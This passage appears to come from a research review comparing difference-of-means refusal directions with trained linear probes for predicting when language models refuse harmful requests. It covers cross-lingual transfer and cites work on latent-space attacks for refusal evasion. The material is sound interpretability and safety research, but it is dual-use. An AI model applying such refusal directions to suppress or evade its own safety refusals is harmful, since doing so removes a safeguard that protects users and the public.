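*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) computes a difference-of-means direction from harmful and harmless prompts in each language and reports that the directions transfer between languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, points out that Yoruba was the only truly low-resource language in that work, and that transfer was limited in Yoruba. She added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

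Refusal directions transferred broadly across languages when they came from a language in which the model's safety training works at least partly. Directions from languages in which that training mostly fails did not reliably change refusal in any language tested, including other languages where it mostly fails.

The four cases suggest a likely explanation. Suppose a model answers every harmless request in some language and refuses a share $q$ of the harmful ones. In the two-axis example, the class averages then differ by 2 in harmfulness but by only $2q$ in refusal. The difference-of-means direction therefore gives the two nearly equal weight at $q = 0.98$, but at $q = 0.2$ it gives refusal only a fifth of the weight of harmfulness. When $q$ is low, the model answered most requests in both classes, so the direction contains little about refusal. Sorting the prompts by whether the model refused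 them would fix this if there are enough refusals.

Both studies tested whether difference-of-means directions change a model's behaviour, and neither used trained probes. No one has tested how well either method predicts refusal in a new language.

### Predicting refusal with both methods

Only one of these studies compares trained probes with differences of means while holding harmfulness fixed, and it is small. An appendix to *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) uses 70 harmful prompts under the same conditions. The model refused 41 and answered 29. The appendix reads activations at the first four tokens of the model's reply, so it doesn't test whether refusal can be predicted before the reply begins.

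| Method | Best AUROC | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.727 | Layer 27, first generated token |
| Logistic regression | 0.85 | Layer 21 |

The difference of means scored between 0.60 and 0.72 at most of the other layers and tokens. Logistic regression's advantage was similar with two penalty strengths. It appeared at every size tested in the Qwen family, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but not in SmolLM2, which is from another family. With so few prompts, the 95% margins of error are about ±0.09 for logistic regression and ±0.12 for the difference of means, and picking the best layer inflates both scores.

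*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* interprets the gap as evidence that the decision to refuse is spread over many dimensions. The gap doesn't establish that, because logistic regression also scores activations along a single direction. It shows only that the difference of means was not the best direction, as happens when activations within a class vary widely along it.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a trained direction with a difference of means for another kind of refusal, in which a model declines a factual question instead of answering it wrongly. The two directions had a cosine of 0.46. The plane where activations varied most contained 96% of the length of the difference of means, compared with 47% for the trained direction. The trained direction was closer to the covariance-corrected difference of means than to the uncorrected one.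 But a model can decline a factual question because it doesn't know the answer, so the angle may be different for harmful requests.

*Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (2026) also scores both kinds of probe against the model's replies, but only on harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered. A probe that detects only harmfulness could therefore get a perfect score.

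Only trained probes have been tested on larger datasets. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) trains a linear probe on replies to jailbreaks, harmless chat and prompts chosen to provoke needless refusals. Of the 5,234 replies, 2,728 were refusals, and the probe was 89.19% accurate on test data, compared with about 52% for always predicting refusal. This mix of prompts makes it harder for the probe to succeed by detecting harmfulness, though how much harder depends on how many prompts were harmful and refused, harmful and answered, harmless and refused, or harmless and answered. The probe reads the token that ends the model's reasoning, and by then the model may have already stated its decision in words.

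A detector should at least beat a prediction that needs no activations. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the probability that the model will begin its reply with "I can't", which had an AUROC of 0.764 on a balanced sample of replies from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. That is higher than the best difference of means in the 70-prompt comparison, although that comparison used only harmful prompts, which made the task harder. Running this baseline on the same prompts would show whether either direction adds information beyond the model's next-word probabilities.
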